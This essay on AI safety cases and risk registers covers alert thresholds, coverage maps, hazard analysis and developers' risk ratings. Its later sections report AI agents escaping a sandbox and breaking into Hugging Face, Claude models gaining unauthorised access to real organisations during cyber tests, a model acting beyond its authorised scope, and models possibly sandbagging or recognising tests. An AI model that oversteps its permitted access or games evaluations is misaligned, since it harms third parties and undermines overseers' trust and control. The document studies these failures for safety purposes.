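Clymer and colleagues design their safety case to account for change. Their hypothetical developer keeps its red team working after release. The testers search social media and black markets for new ways past the safeguards, as attackers would, and the developer retrains its model and filters on these methods every 24 hours. It also keeps recalculating the annual risk from the red team's latest results.

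The argument also depends on the developer repairing its safeguards or restricting access within a month if the safeguards suddenly stop working. The case can therefore fail if the developer responds too slowly, even when the model and its safeguards are unchanged. The only evidence listed for the developer's speed is its own written policy. Clymer and colleagues suggest practising the response before release, and the results of a timed drill would be much better evidence than the policy.

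*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes automating the updates during development. The basic unit is an assertion, a machine-readable record of one property of one component. It contains the measured value, the test conditions, a link to the logs, and a digital fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the tested file. The assertions form a graph in which each one links to whatever it depends on. When a developer changes a component, the software follows the links and rechecks only the parts the change affects.

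The software can also calculate some new values without a new test. In Zhao's example, a chatbot draws on 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 95%, and the developer adds 2,000 with an accuracy of 80%. The software takes the weighted average, 92%. That is correct for the whole collection, but if half of users' questions concern the new documents, the accuracy across their questions is 87.5%.

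Another rule covers two models that vote on an answer. Zhao suggests giving the pair the weaker model's robustness score, as a conservative choice. Suppose the scores mean that one model withstands 80% of attacks and the other 60%. If one wrong vote were enough to spoil the answer, the pair would withstand only the attacks that both models withstand, which could be as few as 40%. An automated graph would pass such an overestimate on to every assertion that depends on the pair's score.

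In Zhao's case study, a chatbot's rate of factual errors rises from 2% to 5% while it is already in use. Passing a 3% limit triggers an alert, and passing a 4% limit makes the system restore the previous version. The case study doesn't show the framework blocking any deployments, although the abstract says the prototype and case study show it blocking those that break a safety policy. Zhao describes the case as illustrative, and the paper contains no measurements of the prototype, such as how long its checks took or how many faults it caught.

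Restoring the previous version might not help. According to Zhao, the errors likely arose because users had started asking about topics the documents didn't cover well. Any tests of the previous version would predate that shift, so the evidence for that version would have expired too.

### Applying one model's results to the next

Retesting every version is expensive, and some tests take longer than the time between versions. Google released two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro six weeks apart in 2025, which is too short to repeat a trial like the eight-week biology trial by Hong and colleagues.

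According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company sets an alert threshold well below each critical capability level. If a model stays below the threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of testing will reach the critical level. It also tests when it sees an exceptional jump in capability.

The shortcut is sound if capabilities improve gradually enough. Suppose the critical level is a score of 80, the alert threshold is 60, and the developer tests every six months. If scores rise by 2 points a month, a model just below 60 will have successors at about 72 by the next test. If they rise by 4 points a month, the successors will reach about 84, and the developer may release one above the critical level before testing again. The 20-point margin between the two levels also has to cover poor elicitation. If the first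 model could have scored 70 with better elicitation, even 2 points a month would take its successors to 82.

For the second version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind relied on the first version's results in every area except cybersecurity, where that version had reached an alert threshold. It repeated some of the cybersecurity tests and found little change. The new version solved 22 of the 48 challenges on the main benchmark, up from 21, and the company concluded that the model remained below the critical level. Reusing earlier results in this way directs testing to the area with the smallest safety margin.

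The main objection is that developers deliberately improve many of the abilities in question. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that situational awareness and some of the abilities that underlie stealth and deception make an AI product more useful. The paper therefore argues that a safety case should explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it, instead of relying on the testing schedule.

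Progress in a later release was uneven. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model succeeded almost every time on three situational-awareness challenges that no other model had solved consistently. It scored 77% on a set of abstract puzzles, up from 31% for Gemini 3 Pro, the model it was based on. The two models performed about equally well on stealth tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below the alert threshold for misalignment because it was inconsistent on the other awareness challenges. Google DeepMind could confirm this only because it ran a full evaluation of the new model instead of relying on the old results.

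Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) requires a full assessment of a later version only when that version is materially more capable and the company believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To check, staff look at general benchmarks after further training and may run quick versions of the tests for dangerous capabilities. The company may also test more often, or adjust its alert thresholds, if progress becomes too fast for its safety margin.

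These rules answer part of the objection, but they cover only what the model can do. Giving the same model access to production servers probably wouldn't trigger a new assessment. Behaviour may also change abruptly even when capability improves gradually. A coding agent may start deleting the wrong files after retraining without becoming any more capable.

The framework also allows the company to update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the risk seems acceptable and the critical level still seems distant. That could correct a threshold that was too cautious. But it would also shorten the warning, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the company was correcting the threshold or changing it to fit the evidence.

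Developers sometimes use a stronger model's results as evidence about a weaker one. Fortune reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model and that the company's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. OpenAI also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose evaluation had found some risks below the threshold for withholding release. If a model passes a test for a dangerous ability, the result is better evidence about weaker models than about stronger ones. But the tested model has to be stronger in that particular ability, and a lead on many benchmarks doesn't establish that.

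A developer that uses the alert-threshold shortcut could enter it in the evidence register like any other item, with an expiry date and a trigger. In the example with a critical level of 80, the assumption would expire at the next six-monthly test, or sooner if any version gained 10 points on a quick test that the developer runs on every version. The other 10 points of the margin would cover poor elicitation.

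## Untested conditions and unlisted risks

Expiry dates and triggers help only with evidence the developer already has. Suppose that only 60 of the coding agent's 3,000 clean-up tasks took place in large projects. The register has a row for the risk of destructive commands, but the developer knows little about that risk for customers with large projects. It can learn more by adding large projects to the test. A harm missing from the register, such as running up a customer's computing bill, is a different problem, because no number of clean-up tasks would prompt anyone to add a row for it.

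### Coverage maps

Chip designers have dealt with untested conditions for decades. A processor can be in far more states than anyone could test, and a flaw is very expensive to fix after manufacture. Their method, coverage-driven verification, later spread to self-driving cars. In 2026, on The Foretellix CTO Blog, Yoav Hollander, one of the method's originators, proposed that AI developers use it for alignment. His company, Foretellix, sells testing software for self-driving cars.

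Engineers first choose the dimensions along which conditions vary, such as the weather, the type of road and the behaviour of other drivers. Each dimension has a list of values. A category, which Hollander calls a bucket, is a combination of these values, such as snow on a motorway. The coverage map shows how thoroughly engineers have tested each category. Software generates the tests and randomly varies whatever the category doesn't specify, so a test of snow on a motorway might take place at night or behind a lorry.

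For alignment, Hollander suggests dimensions such as the kind of temptation the model faces, the role it is playing and how severe the consequences would be. Nobody can test every combination, so he would start with single dimensions or pairs. Six dimensions with four values each, for example, would give 4,096 full combinations but only 240 pairs of values, and each test would cover 15 of those pairs. Three hundred random tests would cover each pair about 19 times on average and have a 99% chance of including any given combination of three values. But a failure that needs particular values on all six dimensions would have a 93% chance of not appearing in any of them.

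Testers revise the map as they find failures. In one of Hollander's examples, an AI running a simulated company colludes with a competitor on price. Testers first run many variations of that scenario to see how far the problem extends. If the map already has a category for it, the developer trains the model more thoroughly on that category. If not, the testers add a category or split an existing one, perhaps separating long-term from short-term profit. They then check the fix on random scenarios that the model didn't see in training.

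### A low failure rate from too few tests

Hollander illustrates the map with three invented categories. Coverage here is the number of tests run as a share of the number expected.

| Temptation | Model's role | Coverage | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Chief executive | 23% | 0.5% |
| Self-preservation | Assistant | 100% | 1.1% |
| Reputation | Researcher | 95% | 5.2% |

The chief executive has the lowest measured failure rate of the three, less than half the assistant's, but it may be less safe than the assistant. Suppose the developer planned 870 tests for each category but ran only 200 for the executive. The executive's 0.5% would then be one failure in 200 tests, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.3%. The assistant failed 10 times in 870 tests, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.9%.

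The coding agent's register has the same problem. Its 3,000 clean tasks supported an upper limit of 100 destructive commands per 100,000 tasks, but the 60 tasks in large projects, taken alone, support a much weaker limit of about 4,900. If large projects make up 10% of customers' work, combining the limits for large and small projects gives about 580 for all customers. That is above the criterion of 200, so the developer should reopen the risk it had retired.

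In a later post on The Foretellix CTO Blog, Hollander proposes tracking whatever nobody checked as "first-class residual risk". He acknowledges that AI companies already find failures, retrain and test again, but he considers it new to do this against an explicit map that keeps the untested categories on record. Even a small untested category can matter a great deal. If 1% of customers' tasks fall in one, the test results can't rule out failure on all of them, which would mean 1,000 incidents per 100,000 tasks.

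For most untested categories, assuming the worst is far too pessimistic. An agent that deletes nothing it shouldn't in nine programming languages will probably behave the same way in a tenth. But the developer is relying on an argument that the languages are similar, and the safety case should include it. That argument would be much weaker if the untested category were live databases.

Hollander describes a real example of uneven coverage on The Foretellix CTO Blog (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI reported that an internal model, told to post its results only to Slack, had also posted them publicly on GitHub, as the benchmark's instructions said to do. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has rules for such conflicts. In the Spec's public test suite, Hollander counted 47 prompts for the general clause on whose instructions take priority. He found none for the clause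 on when a user implicitly gives authority to a tool's output, or for the two clauses on asking before an irreversible action.

OpenAI says it measures agents' behaviour with internal evaluations, so its full coverage may be better. But it tested its new safeguards by replaying situations where the model had already misbehaved. Hollander would also vary who gave the conflicting instruction, whether the action was reversible and how late in the task the conflict arose.

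### Limits of the map

Hollander admits that the dimensions can multiply without end, and calls this perhaps the hardest problem. A self-driving car has one job, but an AI chief executive might run a restaurant chain or a set of vending machines, and each business adds its own dimensions. A developer could map one kind of business at a time, or organise the map by how harm occurs, but he isn't sure either would be practical. The coding agent is an easier case because its work varies less.

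Failure rates also don't predict how often a system will fail under attack, because an attacker, unlike snow on a road, looks for the conditions in which the system performs worst. If one wording in 10,000 gets past a filter, an attacker who finds it will use it every time.

The model being tested may try to defeat the evaluation. Hollander thinks random variation can make tests harder for a model to recognise, and that testing its abilities alongside its behaviour may help to reveal deliberate underperformance. He says neither would work against a sufficiently capable model that already had its own goals. He recommends the method for models that are mostly aligned, to find the unusual conditions in which they are misaligned.

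Even a category with 100% coverage can show no failures because the grading software checks for the wrong thing. Hollander also wants the same map to guide both training and testing. That would be efficient, but any condition missing from the map would then be missing from both.

One reader objected that coverage matters little if a developer relies on giving its model a good character, since experience doesn't make human chief executives more ethical. Hollander replied that the developer would still need to find out in which situations the character held. An instruction to be good covers price collusion only by implication, so it leaves more for tests to discover than a detailed list of rules would. This is a reasonable answer, but Hollander says he based his proposal on an analogy with chips and cars, which may fail for the most capable systems.

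### How risks get onto the list

Hollander calls an unlisted risk a "spec bug", meaning that the specification omits something people care about. Such bugs are obvious once somebody finds them, but nobody can list them all beforehand. He suggests looking for ideas in antitrust cases and governance scandals, much as car engineers read accident databases.

Older industries have more systematic methods. Ziosi and colleagues describe one in which a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process. For a water heater, "more pressure" leads to a burst tank, which is already a known worry, but "less heat" leads to bacteria, which a team thinking about bursts might have overlooked.

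Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for hazards in how a system is controlled. Analysts draw a diagram of what controls each process, which commands it gives and what feedback it receives. They then ask when giving or withholding each command would be unsafe, and what could cause this. In a water heater, for example, the thermostat controls the heating element using the water temperature as feedback. Leaving the element on when the water is already hot is unsafe. This could happen because the thermostat is stuck, or because it works correctly but measures a part of the tank where the water stays cool. A list of component failures would miss the second cause.

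*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to AI. For one hazard, it requires safeguards to match the model's capabilities and autonomy at all times. If the model outgrows them, the system must detect the mismatch and either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model. An analyst can then ask who would notice the mismatch, from what evidence, and how long they would take to act, none of which can be learned from a benchmark score.

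In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published safety case about controlling an AI system and found causes of harm that a less structured analysis may miss. One application can't establish how many real hazards STPA would catch. Mylius also reports that the leading AI companies don't describe in detail any structured approach to finding hazards.

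Outside reviewers can also help find unlisted risks. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers work out their own pathways to harm and compare them with the developer's. The comparison also allows a rough estimate of how many risks both teams missed, with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the developer lists 20 risks and the reviewers list 15, with 10 in common. The reviewers found half of the developer's risks. If they also found half of all risks, the total is 30. The two lists together contain 25, so both teams missed five. The true number is probably higher, because both teams have read the same research and are likely to overlook the same things.

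Incident databases are a third source, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that many rely on voluntary reports. These databases may therefore contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones. Published lists of AI risks can also help, though they may look more complete than they are. A register should record how its authors identified risks and what they assumed, so that readers can judge what might be missing.

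*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one framework 0% for identifying unknown risks because it mentions no procedure for finding new ones before deployment. One of that framework's criteria for a dangerous capability area is that the company can measure it, so a harm that is hard to test could be left off the list.

### Can testing show what a model cannot do?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on a model's abilities, partly because testers may fail to elicit an ability. They add that a model that can almost do each part of a dangerous task might learn the rest from instructions and examples while it works.

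Testers look only for abilities they have thought of, so Barnett and Thiergart's argument also covers unlisted risks. They suggest that a model trained on genetic data as well as text might notice biological threats that people have missed and so have not written tests for.

Later work partly supports them. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) could not rule out that most of the models it tested belonged in a higher-risk zone for biological and chemical harm, and said that any stronger claim would need detailed threat modelling. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research. METR was assessing the argument, so its conclusion doesn't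 mean that the risk was high.

In an earlier review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. This shows that informed outsiders can accept an upper estimate of risk. But the estimate came from an argument covering nine pathways to harm, and it didn't require anyone to establish the limits of what the models could do. The estimate is compatible with Barnett and Thiergart's advice not to rely mainly on evaluations.

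The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence for their argument. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated its sandbox, the isolated environment where the agents worked, before the agents escaped it. Those tests had not shown the limit of what the agents could do. The agents also pooled work and computing power from evaluations that should have been separate, which OpenAI thinks took them well beyond what one agent might achieve.

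The benchmark contained 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their shared message board came from those 198, and the agents caused much of the trouble while trying to complete tasks that seemed too hard for them. A developer who read the earlier failures as a sign that the models were not yet dangerous could have missed this risk.

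### When the test causes the harm

Engineers treat a pressure test as a source of risk in itself. They prefer to fill the tank with water because a tank full of compressed air bursts far more violently. The disclosures of July 2026 raise the question of whether AI developers had treated their own evaluations as a source of risk.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking abilities. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, in incidents dating back to April. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular,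 an outside company that ran the tests.

OpenAI disclosed a similar case at Irregular. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that models took 19 actions to try to hack third parties during UK safety tests.

Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 is a rate of about 4 per 100,000, far below the coding agent's limit of 200 per 100,000. But all six involved Irregular's test environment, so the rate there must have been higher. Averaging over all the runs hides this, just as the 3,000 clean-up tasks hid the 60 large projects.

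The people who built the tests had foreseen most of what went wrong:

| What went wrong | Evidence that someone had foreseen it | Why the protection failed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox | OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox | The agents found weaknesses that nobody knew about |
| Anthropic's models reached the internet | Anthropic believed the environment was sealed off | Nobody had carefully checked every connection |
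| An invented target shared its name with a real website | Irregular normally checks for such overlaps | The check missed a little-known site |

In the register's terms, OpenAI had listed the risk of escape but tested the protection under too few conditions. Anthropic's protection was almost untested. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a hazard that its staff knew about and looked for but missed.

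A source gave Axios a somewhat different account, in which the sandbox had internet access to make the tests realistic, but the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If that is right, one side accepted a risk that the other didn't know was unresolved.

Harm that testing causes to third parties is harder to find in published risk assessments. According to METR's summary, Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage covers misaligned actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. Anthropic's incidents don't fit this description. The company says its models were pursuing their assigned tasks, mostly on the assumption that the targets were simulated. The damage was serious for the affected organisations but far from catastrophic.

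METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closer. It is a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from agents used inside four AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. That scope could include agents escaping from a test, but a mistaken attack on a stranger's website would not fit it well. So the harm was at most part of a broader category, though the companies may have listed it privately. Anthropic now says that a test environment with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk", and that it needs to change how it models such threats.

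A register that covers only the released system would also miss this harm. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. The entry for the released product could therefore correctly show a low risk even if the same model was dangerous in testing. A test with the safeguards off needs its own entry, with an owner and a criterion that the test environment must meet before the test starts.

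STPA would lead an analyst to ask who could stop such a run and what they would know. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who responded to a security incident on 5 July did not understand the significance. OpenAI's monitors for dangerous reasoning were not running on these evaluations. The company says the current version of the monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

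Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own (OECD, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests*, 2026). The two affected organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so neither could have reported them to an incident database.

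## Measuring progress within a release and between models

Anyone judging a developer's progress, within one release or from one model to the next, has to separate changes in the system from changes in what people know about it. When Anthropic discovered in July 2026 that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, it learned more about the danger they posed, but the discovery did not make them more dangerous. Similarly, a long run of good results can lower a risk estimate without making the system any safer.

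### Five measures applied to one register

The coding agent's register listed four risks. The developer had retired one, left two open and never tested the fourth. Suppose it now builds a successor and repeats the tests, and only one result changes. The developer runs 1,500 tasks with planted passwords instead of 300, and the successor leaks none, which retires the risk of leaked credentials. But the successor can also rent cloud servers for long jobs, which adds a fifth, untested risk that it runs up a large bill for a customer.

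| Measure | First agent | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Risks retired | 1 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Risks open | 2 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Highest limit among tested risks, per 100,000 tasks | About 1,000 | About 590 |
| Risks untested | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The first three measures improved, but the number of untested risks doubled, and each column has three risks that the developer has not retired. The table doesn't show whether the successor is safer. The first agent may have leaked passwords just as rarely, in which case the only change for customers is a new risk of unknown size.

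The highest limit can also penalise a developer for testing. If the developer ran a small first test of the billing risk and all 29 tasks were clean, the limit for that risk would be about 10,000 per 100,000. The highest limit in the register would then jump from 590 to about 10,000, even though the developer would know more than before.

Measuring progress by the share of untested risks can penalise a developer for noticing a harm. Suppose the first agent could also rent servers, but the developer thought of the billing risk only while working on the successor. The table would look the same, even though the risk already existed with the first agent. It is fairer to compare the two agents on the four risks that both registers list, and to report additions separately. On those four, the developer went from one retired risk to two, and still has one untested.

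The fifth measure, risk reduction per unit of effort, works for comparing two fixes for the same risk, tested in the same way. It is misleading when used to compare a test with a fix. Suppose the credential test took two person-weeks and lowered the limit from 1,000 to 200, or 400 per person-week. Suppose engineers then spent ten person-weeks on a better security scanner, which cut the rate of insecure code from 300 to 50 per 100,000 tasks, or 25 per person-week. By this measure the test was 16 times as productive as the scanner, although only the scanner prevented any incidents. Before approving a test, a manager should instead ask whether any result could change the release decision.

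### More tasks, and different harms

All these limits are rates, so they don't show how many incidents will happen. If customers give the first agent a million tasks a year, a limit of 200 per 100,000 permits 2,000 incidents. If they give the successor ten million, the same limit permits 20,000.

To hold the total at 2,000, the developer would need a limit of 20 per 100,000, which takes about 15,000 clean tasks instead of 1,500. The successor has retired none of its five risks under that limit. A customer choosing between the two agents will care more about the rate, and an insurer or regulator will care more about the total, so a developer should publish both.

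The sum of the limits is a poor measure of harm because it counts every incident equally. The developer added up the limits in its safety case, where the top claim was itself a number of incidents. Suppose a destructive command costs a customer £2,000 on average and a security flaw costs £100. At their limits of 100 and 590 per 100,000 tasks, destructive commands could cost £200,000 and flaws £59,000, so the retired risk could be costing customers more than three times as much as the open one. Halving the flaws would reduce the number of incidents by 43% but the loss by only 11%.

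Some entries can't be added together, because the limit for hidden instructions is a share of instructions obeyed rather than a number of incidents per task. Severity scores don't solve the problem, because few have a sound basis. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

### Anthropic's ratings

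Developers' published records are much coarser than this register. Since October 2025, Anthropic has rated misalignment risk in words. This is the risk that its models act against people's intentions and contribute to serious harm. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating. Later ones appeared in documents such as Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview and *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

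| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | All models in the Risk Report | Low |

Anthropic described the risk as very low for nine months, although it thought the risk had risen in April. It noted the increase only in a qualifying phrase. Similarly, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the risk as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models.

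Mistakes are also hard to notice when risk is rated in words. The summary of the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 gave the alignment risk as "low" until 25 June, when Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" to match a later section. Someone who tracked only the summaries would have recorded a false rise and fall in risk.

The change to "low" in August was deliberate. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. If these include the break-ins the company disclosed on 30 July, at least some had already happened when it rated Opus 5 "very low" on 24 July, so the new rating partly corrects the old one.

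The July and August ratings also differ in what they cover. The July card covers how one new model changes the overall assessment, while the August report covers many models, including "Model 2", an unreleased system that Axios describes as apparently more powerful than Mythos. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report's coverage date was 15 July, which was nine days before Anthropic released Opus 5. The type of harm being rated has also changed over the series. In 2025 it was a contribution to "later catastrophic outcomes", while the rating for Opus 5 refers to "significantly harmful outcomes", which seems broader.

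These differences affect any comparison with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September. Anthropic had adopted the rating "low" a month earlier, citing incidents that Opus 5.5 could not have caused. A rating of "low" for Opus 5.5, next to "very low" for Opus 5, would therefore not by itself show that the newer model is less trustworthy.

The April rating shows that residual risk can rise while safety work improves. Anthropic reported that its monitoring and alignment assessment had both improved since Opus 4.6, but still rated the risk from Mythos Preview higher. It said it would need to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz attributes the trend to capabilities improving faster than alignment techniques. He also warns against treating the absence of a disaster as strong evidence that the risk is falling. Both are judgements rather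 than measurements, but increased use alone can outweigh a safety improvement. If a developer halves its agent's incident rate per task while customers give the agent ten times as many tasks, there will be five times as many incidents.

### Risk Reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and, less often, a Risk Report covering all its models. The Risk Report explains how the models' abilities, the threats and the safeguards relate to one another. Each system card states how the new model changes that assessment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes a schedule of one Risk Report every three to six months.

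The argument about misalignment in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) resembles a safety case. Its eight main claims include that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that known misalignment should do little harm, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as underestimating how often models recognise that they are being tested.

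If future editions keep these claims, readers will be able to see which of them has weakened, which would be far more useful than a change from "very low" to "low". They can't easily do this for the first two editions because the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) called the threat "sabotage" and organised the argument around different claims.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments at least four times. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR (March 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. But it questioned how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested and the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour.

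METR's review in May shows most clearly how a rating can rest on weak evidence. Anthropic wanted to show that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The model had already reached the top of most relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on surveying 16 of its staff about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

The lowest answer available was a chance below 50%, which, as METR points out, could mean any probability from 0% to 50%. Five people first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their responses and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. However, one of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR (2026) treated this as a significant error in how Anthropic had presented its evidence.

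METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five respondents hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1%". It still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of outside evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated a field of research during months of public use.

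The March review had relied on similar reasoning. METR wrote that it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use without a major incident. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a test in January. Anthropic didn't discover this until August. The break-in was neither a catastrophe nor part of public use, so it doesn't contradict METR's conclusion, but it shows that an absence of known incidents offers little reassurance before somebody has searched for them.

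Anthropic's search in July had missed this case, which the company found while assembling transcripts to share with METR for an outside review. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found no other incident as serious.

The terms of these reviews are still restrictive. In the spring, Anthropic could veto publication, and METR said it wanted to limit that power to redacting sensitive information. Anthropic still had the veto in October over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future.

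A veto can matter even if nobody uses it, because reviewers may soften criticism to avoid one. In the spring, METR could at least say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders might have noticed if no review had appeared.

### OpenAI's cyber classification

OpenAI publishes a different kind of rating, based on how dangerous a model's abilities are. Its "Critical" level is above "High". In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, its first launch at that level. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level.

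These levels measure inherent risk, the risk before safeguards. OpenAI restricted Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests. The change from High to Critical therefore doesn't show whether Astra's residual risk is higher or lower than that of GPT-5.3-Codex. It also doesn't show that OpenAI's models are riskier than Anthropic's, because Anthropic's "low" rating takes safeguards into account.

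Later in September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. A count of retired risks would show no progress, although OpenAI had avoided a risk to the public by not releasing the model. Any risk from using the model inside the company remained.

AISI's December results for a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, show what that model can do with its safeguards off. They provide no evidence that OpenAI had fixed the problem with GPT-6.1.

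### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Neither company attaches a number to its levels of risk, and neither does most of the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The paper also calculates what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the 12 for every criterion.

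| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A measure of residual risk most needs a defined risk tolerance, but all 12 companies' frameworks scored below 25% on defining one, often because they use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Collman and colleagues had earlier found the same gap at five companies.

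Independent checking is also weak, but it should be easier to improve. Combining every best practice yields 75% for governance, which includes audits and board oversight, so companies could probably raise their scores there a lot by copying one another. They could not do the same for risk analysis, where the combined score is only 39%.

The researchers scored written commitments, which may not match what companies do, and checked whether each commitment was present rather than how good it was. A company could therefore raise its score by rewriting a document, and one with careful practices but a vague framework would score badly.

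### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target." Yu and colleagues think that safety benchmarks with fixed metrics are prone to this problem. A register is too, particularly if the release manager's bonus depends on it.

The easiest way to make the register look better is to split a risk that is easy to retire into several entries. Suppose the developer replaces the successor's entry for destructive commands with five entries, such as deleting files, overwriting files and emptying databases. The 3,000 clean tasks are enough to retire all five. The register now has six retired risks out of nine instead of two out of five, and the untested share has fallen from 40% to 22%. If each new entry also gets its own limit of 200 incidents per 100,000 tasks, the developer has raised the total it allows for destructive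 commands from 200 to 1,000.

The remedy is to fix the list of risks at the start of a release and, if a risk is later split, to require that its parts together stay within the original limit. No AI developer appears to have published a risk register that would let anyone try this. The closest example is the Future of Life Institute's safety index, which kept 35 indicators from its previous edition and added two. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between the editions, while Anthropic's stayed at C+. The stable list makes these grades easier to compare, but the comparison is imperfect because the new indicators cover major incidents and military use, which the reviewers had not graded before.

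A developer can also loosen the criterion. If a manager raised the insecure-code limit to 600, as in the earlier example, the successor would have three retired risks out of five. Companies have already done something similar with whole frameworks. The SaferAI researchers found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Regulation may also encourage companies to promise less, since California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

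Some changes to a criterion are reasonable, because the first version may have been poor. A developer that changes a limit should publish its reason and report the results under both versions, as in "two retired under the old limit, three under the new". Anthropic has done part of this in its August report, which lists changes since the previous edition, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The SaferAI researchers say that without such change logs, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker promise.

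A measure can also stop being useful without anyone gaming it. Anthropic once used a set of research tasks to rule out dangerous ability, reasoning that a model that failed them couldn't speed up AI research much. Opus 5 beat the thresholds for top human performance on all but two of the tasks, and the company now relies instead on its staff's experience of working with the model and on whether AI has doubled the pace of its progress. "Below the threshold" therefore means something different for Opus 5 than it did for models that failed the tasks.

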